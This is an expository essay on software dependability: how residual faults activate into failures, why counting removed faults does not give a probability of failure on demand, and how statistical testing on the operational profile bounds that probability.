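# Testing, analysis and the evidence for how often residual faults cause failures

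## Faults, activations and failures

Dependability engineering studies whether people can justifiably rely on a computing system. Its traditional subjects are the software and hardware of aircraft, reactors, railways and telephone exchanges, and it now also covers components that developers fit to data instead of writing by hand. Engineers in the field try to make systems fail less often, and they also have to find out how often a given system will fail, because a regulator or customer needs that figure before the system goes into use. Extensive checking does not guarantee that a product will rarely fail, or that anyone knows how often it will.

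### Fault, error and failure

Most of the field's vocabulary follows the taxonomy in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant in a program for years until an input or a state makes it take effect, an event called activation. Residual faults are those still in the product at release.

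Suppose a boiler controller should cut the burner at 90 degrees or above, but the programmer typed "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". The wrong operator is the fault. It stays dormant at 89 degrees and at 91, since both operators give the same result. A reading of exactly 90 activates it, and the variable that controls the burner now holds the wrong value, which is the error. If the controller acts on that value, the boiler stays lit when it should go out, which is the failure. If a new reading of 91 overwrites the variable before the controller acts on it, the fault has been activated and has caused an error, but no failure occurs.

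Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why errors often die out without causing a failure. The system may contain redundancy, intended or accidental, that stops the error from spreading, or the service may never use the corrupted part of the state. They also observe that most residual faults in large and complex software are "elusive", meaning that they take effect only under complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and are hard to reproduce. This tendency has exceptions, some of them spectacular.

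A system fails when it does not do what it is meant to do. A program can satisfy its specification and still fail, because the specification itself can contain the fault. Safety work counts only dangerous failures. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, point out that the same definitions and mathematics apply if "failure" means only dangerous failures.

Other documents use these words differently. According to *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016), "error" in the IEEE software engineering glossary corresponds to "fault" in the 2004 scheme. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts an international standard in which an error can also be a human action, and a fault is the form that error takes in the software.

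### Four ways to deal with faults

The taxonomy sorts the means of achieving dependability into four groups. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the product, for instance through strongly typed programming languages. Fault tolerance stops remaining faults from causing failures, for instance by running two separately designed channels in parallel. Fault removal finds faults and corrects them. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults are present, how many will appear later and their likely consequences.

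Testing belongs to both of the last two groups, fault removal and fault forecasting. Under removal, Avižienis and colleagues list techniques that examine a program without running it, such as inspection, data-flow analysis and theorem proving, alongside tests that run it to find faults. Under forecasting, they list tests that run the program to evaluate it, and add that the inputs should be representative of actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, include that condition in their definition of statistical testing, in which a random process produces test cases with the same probabilities with which they would arise in use. Because both groups include tests that run the program, the distinction between static and dynamic techniques does not separate removal from forecasting. The two kinds of test differ in where their inputs come from.

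The 2004 taxonomy groups fault removal and fault forecasting together as "dependability analysis" because both serve to build confidence in the system.

### Why a fixed program has a probability of failure

Software does not wear out. Given the same inputs, internal state and timing, a program always behaves the same way, so an input that made it fail once will make it fail again under the same conditions until someone removes the fault. Reliability engineers call software failures "systematic", which accurately describes this mechanism. But the failures a user experiences over time depend on which inputs occur, and because those vary unpredictably, the failures can be described with probabilities. Newcomers often conclude that probability does not apply to software, a mistake that Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, attribute to confusing the mechanism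 of a failure with the process by which failures occur.

Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, gives two reasons why a program's next failure is uncertain. Nobody knows which inputs would make the program fail (if the developers knew, they would fix it), and nobody knows for certain which inputs the program will receive. Either reason alone would make the next failure unpredictable.

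The argument requires a broad definition of "input". Some programs fail only occasionally on what looks like the same request, because the failure also depends on processor load, exhausted memory or data left over from an earlier run. The 1997 guidelines by Littlewood and Strigini treat all such factors as part of the input. One can treat the random numbers a program draws the same way.

### Failure regions and the operational profile

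The failure region of a fault is the set of inputs on which that fault causes a failure. For the boiler controller, it is the single reading 90. Regions can also form blocks, strips or scattered points in the space of possible inputs. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) instead counts each separate patch as a region, and notes that one fault may produce many patches and that several faults may share one.

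Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, start from the failure region because they distrust the word "fault". In practice people identify a fault by the change that fixed it, and many different changes would have fixed the same failures. Two teams debugging the same program may therefore report different faults, and different numbers of them. Whether the program fails on a given input is much less ambiguous, at least once the specification is settled. They therefore define a failure region as a set of failing inputs that some change to the program repairs exactly, and they would prefer testers to avoid the word "fault". Most of the literature has not gone that far, but they are right that a count of faults depends partly on who did the counting.

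The operational profile is the probability distribution of inputs in actual use. Write Q(t) for the probability that the next demand on the program is input t, and F₁ to Fₖ for the failure regions of its k faults. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is then the share of the profile that falls inside any of those regions:

pfd = Q(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₖ) = the sum of Q(t) over every input t in at least one region.

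If the regions do not overlap, the pfd equals Q(F₁) + Q(F₂) + … + Q(Fₖ). If they do, the sum counts some inputs more than once and is only an upper limit. Littlewood and Strigini call Q(Fᵢ) the "size" of fault i. Size depends on the users as well as the code, so the same fault can be large at one site and negligible at another if the two sites give the program different inputs.

What counts as one demand depends on the system. Bertolino and Strigini give as examples a plant disturbance that should trigger a shutdown, a whole flight for avionics software and a single run of a batch program. An input can therefore be a long history. If a control program reads two variables in each of 100 cycles, each input is a point in a 200-dimensional space, and nobody specifies a profile over such a space point by point. Frankl and colleagues say that even a crude approximation takes developers considerable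 effort.

### Per demand or per hour

The pfd suits systems that act on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. For a system that works continuously, such as flight control, engineers use a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of exposure. The usual model is a Poisson process, in which the chance of a failure during any very short interval is the interval's length multiplied by a constant rate.

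Reliability targets for control software are set per hour and those for protection software per demand, so they can't be compared directly. Regulators ask for about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour from the flight control software of civil airliners. The software protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain originally had a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, and Littlewood reports that an analysis of the whole reactor's safety case later showed 10⁻³ to be sufficient. To convert a per-demand target into an hourly one, an assessor has to know how often demands arrive. With two demands a year, a protection system with a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ would fail about once in 500 years, or roughly 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour.

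Exposure matters just as much. If demands are independent, the chance of no failure in N demands is (1 − pfd)ᴺ. Bertolino and Strigini calculate that the protection system, with 60 demands over a 30-year life, would have a 94% chance of never failing. They compare it with an airliner type whose fleet makes 3.6 million flights over its life. The probability of failure is far lower, at one in 10 million per flight, but the fleet would have only a 70% chance of never failing.

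Several papers, including those by Frankl and colleagues and by Bertolino and Strigini, use "failure rate" for the probability of failure per input or per execution, which is a pfd in the sense used above.

### Twenty faults against one

Suppose program A contains 20 faults whose failure regions do not overlap, and a random demand has a 1 in 10 million chance of falling into each region. Program B contains a single fault, and a random demand has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling into its failure region. In both programs, every activation causes a failure.

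| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 20 | 1 |
| Probability per demand, each fault | 0.0000001 | 0.001 |
| pfd | 0.000002 | 0.001 |
| Expected failures in 1 million demands | 2 | 1,000 |
| Chance of 1,000 demands without failure | 99.8% | 36.8% |

B has a twentieth as many faults as A but fails 500 times as often. This assumes that A's 20 failure regions are separate, which is the assumption least favourable to A. If they coincided, A's pfd would be 0.0000001 and B would fail 10,000 times as often. A different profile can also reverse the ranking. If B moved to a site where inputs from its failure region arrive a thousand times less often, and A stayed where it is, B's pfd would drop to 0.000001, half of A's, with no change to the code.

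Some real programs have resembled program B. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the first delivered version of the Space Shuttle software contained a fault that had a more than one in 100 chance of upsetting synchronisation at start-up. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket went into service with a fault that was certain to make the mission fail.

### Faults where no line of code is wrong

A learned component takes its behaviour from a model fitted to data. When it gives a wrong answer, there may be no faulty line of code. The program may do its arithmetic exactly as its programmers intended, and the error then comes from the numerical values that the training procedure chose.

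Definitions in the machine learning literature address this by covering more places where a fault can lie. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) counts as a bug any imperfection that causes a mismatch between actual and required conditions, whether it is in the data, the learning program or the software framework. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) traces faults to algorithms, model design and data quality. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) also records a different usage, in which a machine learning fault is an inadequacy in the component's behaviour. This comes close to defining a fault by its failures, which is roughly how Frankl and colleagues had defined faults in ordinary programs. Although it sounds circular, this approach may suit learned components better than looking for a single true cause.

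*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the running example of a component that decides whether a camera image contains a stop sign. Such a component might miss signs that are half covered in snow because its training set held few pictures of them. One engineer may call the gap in the data the fault, and another may point to the fitted weights. Either way, the failure region is the set of images of snowy stop signs on which the component reports no sign. Driving past such a sign activates the fault. The component is as deterministic as any other program, since the same image in the same state produces the same output. Its failure probability comes from the traffic scenes it meets, so it would be higher in winter than in summer.

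In this example, the target is a probability below 0.002 that the component misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The relevant profile contains only images with stop signs, because the target does not cover false detections of signs.

Learned components differ most from ordinary code in how they are repaired. Correcting the boiler controller's operator affects one reading, but retraining a model can shift many weights and may make it fail on some images it used to classify correctly. Frankl and colleagues reserve "fix" for changes that introduce no new failures, so retraining may not count as a fix by their definition. Counting the faults in a learned component is therefore even less informative than counting them in ordinary code, though the pfd still has the same meaning.

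### The assurance case

Developers of critical systems commonly justify their confidence in a system with an assurance case, a structured argument that the system meets a stated claim, together with the supporting evidence and assumptions. An assurance case for safety is usually called a safety case. The international standard that Kläs and colleagues quote calls for a "reasoned, auditable artefact" with explicit assumptions, so that an outsider can follow and challenge each step from the evidence to the top claim.

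If the top claim is a number, such as a pfd below 0.002, the evidence has to support that number. A developer may offer code reviews, static analysis, proofs, tests designed to break the product, tests sampled from expected use, and field records. Any of this work may have improved the product, but an assessor also needs to know which activities provide evidence of its pfd. Kläs and colleagues hold that construction and analysis produce no evidence about how often the residual faults will become active. If they are right, much of a typical case supports something other than the number in its top claim.

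## Why removing faults does not show how often the rest activate

Kläs and colleagues ask which phases of developing a component can supply evidence that it meets a numerical target. They name specification, testing and operation, but leave out construction and analysis. They regard construction and analysis as necessary for reaching the target, since developers use them to avoid and remove faults. But developers cannot cite that work to show that the component has reached the target.

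The claim takes up two sentences of their paper, and they do not derive it. A full argument needs four premises:

1. The pfd depends on which faults remain in the product and on the operational profile.
2. People who remove faults observe the faults they find, and not the ones they miss.
3. Activation rates differ by orders of magnitude from fault to fault, so nobody can work out a failure rate from a number of faults.
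4. People who look for faults do not examine things in proportion to how often they come up in use.

If all four hold, even a long record of fault removal is compatible with a very wide range of pfds for the finished product.

By definition, the pfd depends on both the faults and the profile. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, list the number, size and location of faults as factors, along with the distribution of inputs. Removing faults changes the first three but not the distribution of inputs. The blog Shape of Code (2025) reports a small experiment with generated programs in which changing the random seed altered the number of detected faults by 10 to 20% at most, while changing the distribution of inputs made a much larger difference.

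People who remove faults usually observe only the faults they find. An inspector who reports 12 faults, for example, has learned nothing directly about any others. Proof is an exception, because a correct proof that a program never divides by zero covers every division in it, including those that no reviewer looked at. But the proof covers only that kind of fault, and most removal work is not exhaustive even for one kind.

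Neither code review nor static analysis examines code in proportion to how often it is used. A reviewer reads the code page by page, or spends longest on the parts that look difficult. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, goes through every line, whether users reach it daily or never.

The argument depends heavily on its one empirical premise, which is about activation rates. If every fault activated about equally often, counting faults would be nearly as good as measuring the pfd. Someone who knew that a program started with 100 faults, and removed 50 of them, could say that its pfd had halved.

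### Adams's data on IBM software

In 1984, Ed Adams of IBM published the best-known evidence that rates differ. He wanted to know whether customers should install fixes before the faults caused them trouble. Cobb and Mills (1990) report in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* that he examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each to its origin. They also give his figures, sorted into eight classes by how often a user would meet a failure of that kind. The averages over the nine products are as follows.

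| Years of use per failure | Share of fixes | Share of failures users meet |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The figure of 5,000 years is the combined use of many machines running the same product. A thousand machines accumulate that much use in five years. The last column comes from dividing each share of fixes by the years of use per failure, then scaling the eight results to add up to 100%.

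A third of the fixes dealt with faults that a single user would meet about once in 5,000 years. This class and the next rarest accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see. The faults that caused failures most often accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. One fault of the most frequent kind causes about as many failures as 3,200 of the rarest kind. The pattern hardly varied across the nine products, which included an operating system and a Cobol compiler. In each product, the rarest class accounted for between 31 and 35% of the fixes.

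Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use the same finding to explain why debugging has diminishing returns. Faults with high rates tend to cause failures first, so people fix them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves the program less. The paper illustrates this with failure data from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of execution time, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

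Adams's data set is old and small. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, calls it "tiny" but one of the few public ones that include usage. IBM charged customers by machine usage, so it knew how long each product had run. Most other fault data lack usage figures, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Adams's data also leave out faults that no user reported, so the true share of very rare faults was presumably higher. These limitations do little to weaken the argument, which depends on rates differing widely but not by the same amounts as at IBM.

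### One large fault among a hundred

Suppose a program has 100 faults whose failure regions do not overlap. One of them activates on 1 demand in 1,000, and each of the other 99 on 1 demand in 100 million. Every activation causes a failure. Then

pfd = 0.001 + 99 × 0.00000001 = 0.00100099.

One team removes the 99 small faults, which lowers the pfd to 0.001, an improvement of about 0.1%. Another team, starting from the same program, removes only the large fault, which lowers the pfd to 0.00000099, about a thousandth of what it was. The first team would look 99 times as productive on a chart of faults fixed per month.

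Running the program on 10,000 demands sampled from the operational profile would almost certainly trigger the large fault (the chance of missing it is about 1 in 22,000). The chance of triggering at least one of the other 99 would be about 1%. Unlike the first team's search, this sampling tends to trigger each fault in proportion to the harm it does to reliability.

Suppose now that a team of inspectors finds each fault in the example with a probability of 99%, regardless of its size. On average the inspection cuts the pfd by 99%, to about 0.00001, but hardly any individual program ends up near that average. In 99 cases out of 100 the inspectors remove the large fault, and the pfd is at most a few hundred-millionths. In the remaining case they miss it, and the pfd stays at about 0.001. The inspectors may know from their findings that they removed a fault, but not whether it was the large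 one, because finding a fault does not show how often it activates. To calculate even the average, they would need to know the pfd before the inspection and the probability of finding each fault, and the inspection supplies neither figure.

### What a count of findings can mean

Managers and assessors often see fault removal reported as a count. Stroud, of the London consultancy Adelard, presented a case study of the input and output modules of a mature, widely used industrial process automation system. Engineers had reverse engineered its code from assembly language into C. They then ran Polyspace Bug Finder, a static analysis tool, on 165,785 lines to look for eight kinds of defect, including numerical errors such as division by zero and memory errors such as writing outside an array. The first run gave 2,462 findings, or 14.85 per thousand lines.

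A plant operator cannot work out the modules' failure rate from the figure of 14.85, and it isn't clear how an assessor should use it, even though it sounds high. A finding is a warning about a place in the code, and some warnings are false alarms. Even where the warning is right, a failure requires particular inputs. A division by zero, for example, matters only if the divisor can become zero in service, and how much it matters depends on how often that happens. Some findings may even come from the translation out of assembly language, which can leave odd type conversions in code that works.

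A clean report would not settle the matter either. The wrong comparison operator in the boiler controller is legal code and does not divide by zero or overrun an array, so an analyser looking for defects of that sort would miss it.

Counts are also ambiguous even when every finding is a real fault, because a high count may mean that the code is poor or that someone searched it thoroughly. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) discusses a case study by Fenton and Ohlsson of two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. In both releases, almost all the faults that testers discovered before release were in modules that then showed almost none in operation. This contradicted the common industry expectation that a few "rogue" modules would have the most faults both before and after release.

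Fenton and Neil suspect that differences in testing effort explain this. Modules that yielded many faults may have been tested well, which removed most of their faults, while modules that yielded few may have hardly been tested. They could not check this because nobody had recorded the effort spent on each module. They decline to generalise from one system, but conclude that a high density of faults found before release is more likely to indicate extensive testing than poor quality, and that such figures alone provide no information about faults after release. The disagreement is old. Jones was replying to a correspondent who recalled presentations in which speakers held opposite theories about whether more detected defects meant more or less reliable software.

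If a count of faults found were reported with the effort spent finding them, an assessor could compare modules that had been searched equally hard, which would help in deciding where to search next. The comparison would still not show how often the undetected faults activate.

### Debug testing and coverage

Static analysis and inspection are ways of removing faults, and so is much testing, even though it runs the program. Frankl and colleagues use "debug testing" for any testing whose inputs people choose to provoke failures or to exercise all parts of a program. It includes stress testing, which pushes a program to its limits; boundary testing, which tries values at the edges of allowed ranges; and the various kinds of coverage testing. In statement testing, which is one kind of coverage testing, testers add inputs until every statement has run at least once.

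The boiler controller fails only at a reading of exactly 90 degrees. Tests at 89 and 91 degrees together achieve full statement and branch coverage, but both pass and the fault remains. Boundary testing is excellent for finding this fault, because a boundary tester would try 90 straight away, see the burner stay lit, and correct the comparison operator.

But none of these tests shows how often the boiler reads exactly 90. That reading may come up once a year if the boiler usually runs at 70, or every few minutes if it stays near its limit. The boundary tester chose 90 because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries, and would have chosen it in either case.

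According to Frankl and colleagues, testers can estimate the failure probability directly if they select inputs by sampling from the operational profile. If they select inputs any other way, the chance of hitting a failure region "bears no necessary relation" to the failure probability in use. A program that fails 5% of the tests in a debug test suite, or none of them, may fail on 50% of real demands or on one in a billion.

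### Which kind of testing leaves the more reliable program?

Even if debug testing does not measure reliability, it might still be the better way to achieve it. Developers tend to think so, and few industrial organisations rely on simulating normal operation and waiting for failures. Cobb and Mills, who were promoting a method called Cleanroom, thought the opposite. In Cleanroom, programmers argue for the correctness of their code instead of running it, and separate testers then run it on inputs sampled from expected use. From Adams's figures, Cobb and Mills calculated that a fix prompted by such sampling lengthens the mean time to failure 21 times as much as one prompted by coverage testing. The calculation assumes that coverage testing is as likely to find a fault that rarely causes failures as one that often does, and it ignores any skill the tester has.

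Frankl and colleagues replaced that assumption with a model in which skill can vary. Their other option is "operational testing", in which testers draw inputs from the operational profile and fix whatever fails. Take a program with one failure region, which an input from the profile hits with probability q. One debug test hits it with probability d, the detection rate. If a test hits the region, the developers remove it and the pfd becomes zero. Otherwise the pfd stays at q. After T tests, the expected pfd is

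q(1 − d)ᵀ with debug testing, and q(1 − q)ᵀ with operational testing.

So debug testing is better exactly when d is greater than q. With q at 0.001, 500 operational tests reduce the expected pfd to about 0.0006. The same number of debug tests reduces it to less than 0.00001 if the tester's intuition gives a detection rate of 0.01, but only to 0.00095 if the intuition is bad and the rate is 0.0001. If the two kinds of test differ in price, debug testing is better roughly when d times the number of debug tests the budget allows is greater than q times the number of operational tests it allows.

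With several separate regions, each contributes its own term, and the expected pfd after debug testing is

q₁(1 − d₁)ᵀ + q₂(1 − d₂)ᵀ + … + qₖ(1 − dₖ)ᵀ.

How much debug testing improves a program depends on which failure regions the tester is good at finding. A tester with high detection rates for regions of negligible size, but a low rate for the region that causes most failures, will report many failures and fix them all, yet barely improve the program. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

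In one worked example, a program has six failure regions. One has a probability of 0.01 per demand and the other five have 0.001 each, so the pfd starts at 0.015. To reach the target of 0.01, testers must remove either the large region or all five small ones, using six tests. The debug testers divide the inputs into six groups with one failure region in each, and try one input from each group. Their chance of hitting the large region is 0.01, but they are far better at hitting the small ones.

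| Method | Chance of finding at least one failure | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Debug testing, hits each small region with certainty | 100% | 100% |
| Debug testing, 70% chance for each small region | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Debug testing, 50% chance for each small region | 96.9% | 4.1% |

In the last row, a debug test is 500 times as likely as a random demand to hit each small region. Debug testers are almost sure to find a fault, but they reach the target less often than operational testers, who usually find none. Debug testing still leaves a slightly lower pfd on average (0.0124 against 0.0144), so the better method depends on whether the developer cares about the average or about meeting the target. Frankl and colleagues admit that the case is somewhat contrived.

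They also built an example in which debug testing gives better average reliability even though it finds failures less often. The example has 20 regions, and the debug testers are good at finding only the largest. After 400 tests the expected pfd is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. But debug testing improves reliability more slowly once the largest region is gone, and operational testing catches up after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests the expected pfd is 0.0019 with debug testing and 0.0007 with operational testing. The researchers suggest that developers may do best to combine methods and use them at different stages.

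The model simplifies by assuming that fixes always work, that testers notice every failure, and that two testers who see the same failure make the same repair. It also takes the failure regions as given. Real testers do not know these regions, so they cannot use the model to choose a method for a particular program. Still, it shows that neither method is better in general, and that the number of failures found is a poor guide to the reliability of the program after repair.

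In the model, debug testing is the better choice for extremely reliable programs. If a program fails once in a billion demands, operational testing will almost never provoke a failure, and only a directed search could improve the program. Frankl and colleagues add that even a successful search cannot demonstrate the improvement. The developers would need an infeasible amount of operational testing to show how good the program is.

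### Removal makes products safer

Reviews and static analysis remove faults, and a product that has been through them is usually safer than one that has not, because fewer faults usually mean fewer failures. Kläs and colleagues do not dispute this. They give the claim that developers have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable its own branch in the assurance case, separate from the claim that the pfd is below 0.002.

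If failure regions do not overlap and fixes introduce nothing new,

pfd after removal = pfd before removal − the combined probability of the removed regions.

Removing faults gives good reason to expect a lower pfd, but an assessor who knows neither the starting pfd nor the size of the reduction cannot calculate the current value. A developer who relies on removal alone also does not know when to stop, because the effort spent so far does not show whether the pfd is ten times too high or ten times lower than it needs to be.

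A fix is also not guaranteed to help. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable this can make the program. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures Adams traced were caused by attempts to fix earlier failures. They were promoting a method that avoided debugging, and the figure seems high, but even a much smaller share would matter for a safety-critical product.

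Removing faults does provide evidence in a limited sense. An assessor who has a measured pfd for one version, and good reason to think that the fixes since then were harmless, can argue that the new version is no worse. The pfd comes from the measurement, and the removal work supports applying it to the new version.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All of this assumes that users and the environment produce demands with some stable probability, regardless of where the faults are. The assumption does not hold for an attacker, who looks for inputs that make the system fail and, after finding one, can send it as often as they like.

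In the example of the 100 faults, removing the 99 small ones barely improved reliability because each activates only once in 100 million ordinary demands. But if one of them lets an outsider take control of the machine, an attacker who knows the right input has a chance close to 1 of triggering it on the next attempt. The operational profile of honest users doesn't apply to that attempt or to a debug test, because in both cases someone chose the input on purpose.

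Security therefore has no natural operational profile to sample from. An analyst could build one from recorded attacks and estimate how often the system would fail against them. That estimate would describe past attackers, but future ones will change their methods when the old ones stop working or someone publishes a new technique. A pfd measured in ordinary use is still valid for ordinary use, but it does not measure resistance to attack.

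Removing faults is worth more in this setting, because attackers can no longer use an exploitable fault once the defenders fix it, however rarely ordinary users would have encountered it. But a team that has fixed 500 such faults still does not know from that count whether 5 or 5,000 are left, or how long a determined attacker would need to find the next one.

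## What statistical testing shows, and where it runs out

Testers can measure a pfd by running one frozen version of the program on demands drawn from the operational profile and counting the failures, as long as nobody picks inputs to cause failures. In their 1997 guidelines for the European Space Agency, Littlewood and Strigini write that only this kind of testing directly supports reliability estimates. For safety-critical software the count usually has to be zero, because a regulator is unlikely to accept a product with a known dangerous fault. Most of the statistics therefore deals with series of tests in which the program never fails.

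### How many failure-free tests

A program with a pfd of p gets through n independent demands without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad program is unlikely to survive a long test, but it may be lucky. The tester chooses a small number α, the largest chance of such luck that they will accept, and solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, which gives n = ln α / ln(1 − p).

For a pfd of 0.001 and α = 0.05, n is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, which rounds up to 2,995 tests. With α = 0.01, it is 4,603. A program that passes all 2,995 tests has an upper confidence bound of 0.001 on its pfd at 95% confidence, and passing all 4,603 gives the same bound at 99% confidence.

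When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and the formula becomes n ≈ ln(1/α) / p. Since ln 20 is about 3, n failure-free tests support a 95% bound of about 3/n (the rule of three). The 99% bound is about 4.6/n. A target ten times stricter takes about ten times as many tests, so a pfd of 0.0001 needs 29,956 failure-free tests at 95% confidence.

For a system that works continuously, exposure time replaces the number of tests. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt), and setting that equal to α gives an upper bound on λ of ln(1/α) / t with confidence 1 − α. A thousand failure-free hours support a 95% bound of about 0.003 failures per hour.

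If some tests fail and the program stays as it is, the bound is the value of p at which r or fewer failures in n tests would have probability α:

the sum, for k from 0 to r, of C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of n. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculate that one failure raises the number of demands needed for 0.001 at 99% from 4,603 to 6,636. Three failures in 10,000 demands, an observed frequency of 0.0003, give a 95% bound of about 0.0008.

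A program has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One with a pfd of 0.0005, half the target, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 demands without a failure. For a 95% chance of passing, it needs a pfd of about 0.000017, nearly sixty times lower than the target.

### What the confidence refers to

The 95% describes the testing procedure. A program with a pfd of 0.001 or worse has at most a 5% chance of passing, but this doesn't mean that a program that has passed has a 95% probability of being better than 0.001. If a supplier submits 1,000 programs, each with a pfd of 0.002, on average two or three will pass 2,995 demands, and the claim that their pfd is below 0.001 will be false. The procedure will still have worked as intended, because it will have rejected about 997 of the 1,000 bad programs.

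To put a probability on the program at hand, an assessor has to say what they believed about it before the test. Bayesian statistics starts from such a prior distribution and updates it on the results. If the assessor considers every pfd between 0 and 1 equally likely, then after n failure-free tests

probability that the pfd is below p = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹.

After 4,602 tests without a failure, this Bayesian method gives a 99% probability that the program's chance of failure per test is below 0.001. The classical formula requires one more test, and Littlewood and Wright prove that the difference is always exactly one, however many failures occur. Only the Bayesian method, though, gives a probability about this program.

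Even that is a statement about a parameter, while a plant operator wants to know whether the system will work next year. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculate this directly. They start from a flat prior on the failure rate, so that after t₀ hours without failure the density of the rate is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over all rates gives

∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

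When t = t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To claim an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an assessor must first observe a billion hours without failure.

After the same 1,000 failure-free hours, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.003 per hour, and a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of surviving the next 1,000. The figure of one half is higher because it averages over systems with lower and higher rates, giving more weight to those more likely to have survived the first 1,000 hours.

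Littlewood and Wright warn against treating a pfd as 0.001 once a test has produced a 99% bound at that value. The bound doesn't show where the remaining 1% of probability lies between 0.001 and 1, and the chance of failure on the next demand depends heavily on that. In the extreme case, with all of that 1% at a pfd of 1, the chance would be about 0.011, eleven times the bound. With the flat prior it is only 1 in 4,604.

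Littlewood and Strigini admit that a flat prior is not very realistic, and they also considered whether a developer with good reasons for optimism could get by with less testing. In their example, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts only 1,000. Before the test, one prior that would just meet the requirement afterwards already gives the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

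### Demands from the wrong profile

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets conditions for using the failure-free formula on systems that act on demand. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists them: the tests must have the same distribution as real demands, runs must be independent, some mechanism must detect every failure, and there must be more than 100 tests and no failures. The tested version must also be the one that goes into service. The other conditions are harder to establish than the number of tests.

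A reactor protection system faces several classes of demand, such as different kinds of plant incident, and testers have to estimate how common each will be. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate the effect of a wrong estimate. In their example, 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five classes give a 95% bound of 0.001 on the probability of failure per demand. One class gets only six tests, because the testers expect it to make up 0.2% of demands. If it actually makes up 10.2%, and the most common class correspondingly less, the bound rises to 0.040. Six failure-free tests show only that the program fails on less than about 39% of demands in that class, and 39% of 10.2% is 0.040.

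They also derive a simple approximation for any mismatch:

bound ≈ ln(1/α) × the largest value of pᵢ / nᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of class i in real demands and nᵢ is the number of tests from that class. A class with few tests and an uncertain share is therefore the one to worry about, and extra tests there are a cheap remedy. In the example, 300 more tests of the neglected class bring the worst case down to about 0.0022. With 300 more in each of the five classes, the bound stays at 0.001 even if the share of any class is up to 10 percentage points higher than expected. For 50 very rare classes, a minimum of five tests each would add at most 250 to the 4,600 or so that a 99% bound requires anyway.

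This remedy works only for classes of demand that somebody has listed. If the testers never thought of a kind of incident, the simulator won't produce it, and that class gets no tests.

### A test oracle that misses failures

The reactor example is unusually easy to check because every simulated incident should end in a shutdown, and the tester can easily see whether it did. For a program that calculates a dose or plans a route, the tester needs some other way to determine the right answer for each of thousands of tests.

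If an oracle detects a random half of all failures, a program with a pfd of 0.002 looks like one with 0.001, and the tester has to double the bound. Dividing the bound by the share of failures detected corrects for this if the share is known and the misses are random, but often the misses aren't random. If the boiler controller's specification wrongly had "above 90" instead of "90 or above", an oracle built from it would accept the burner staying lit at exactly 90, and the program could pass a million tests without anyone noticing the failures.

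### Tests that are not independent

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is correct only if the tests are independent. Protection systems come close to meeting this condition because demands on them are rare and they return to their initial state after each one. Other systems don't, because a vehicle that enters fog may make a series of mistakes, and a first failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause more.

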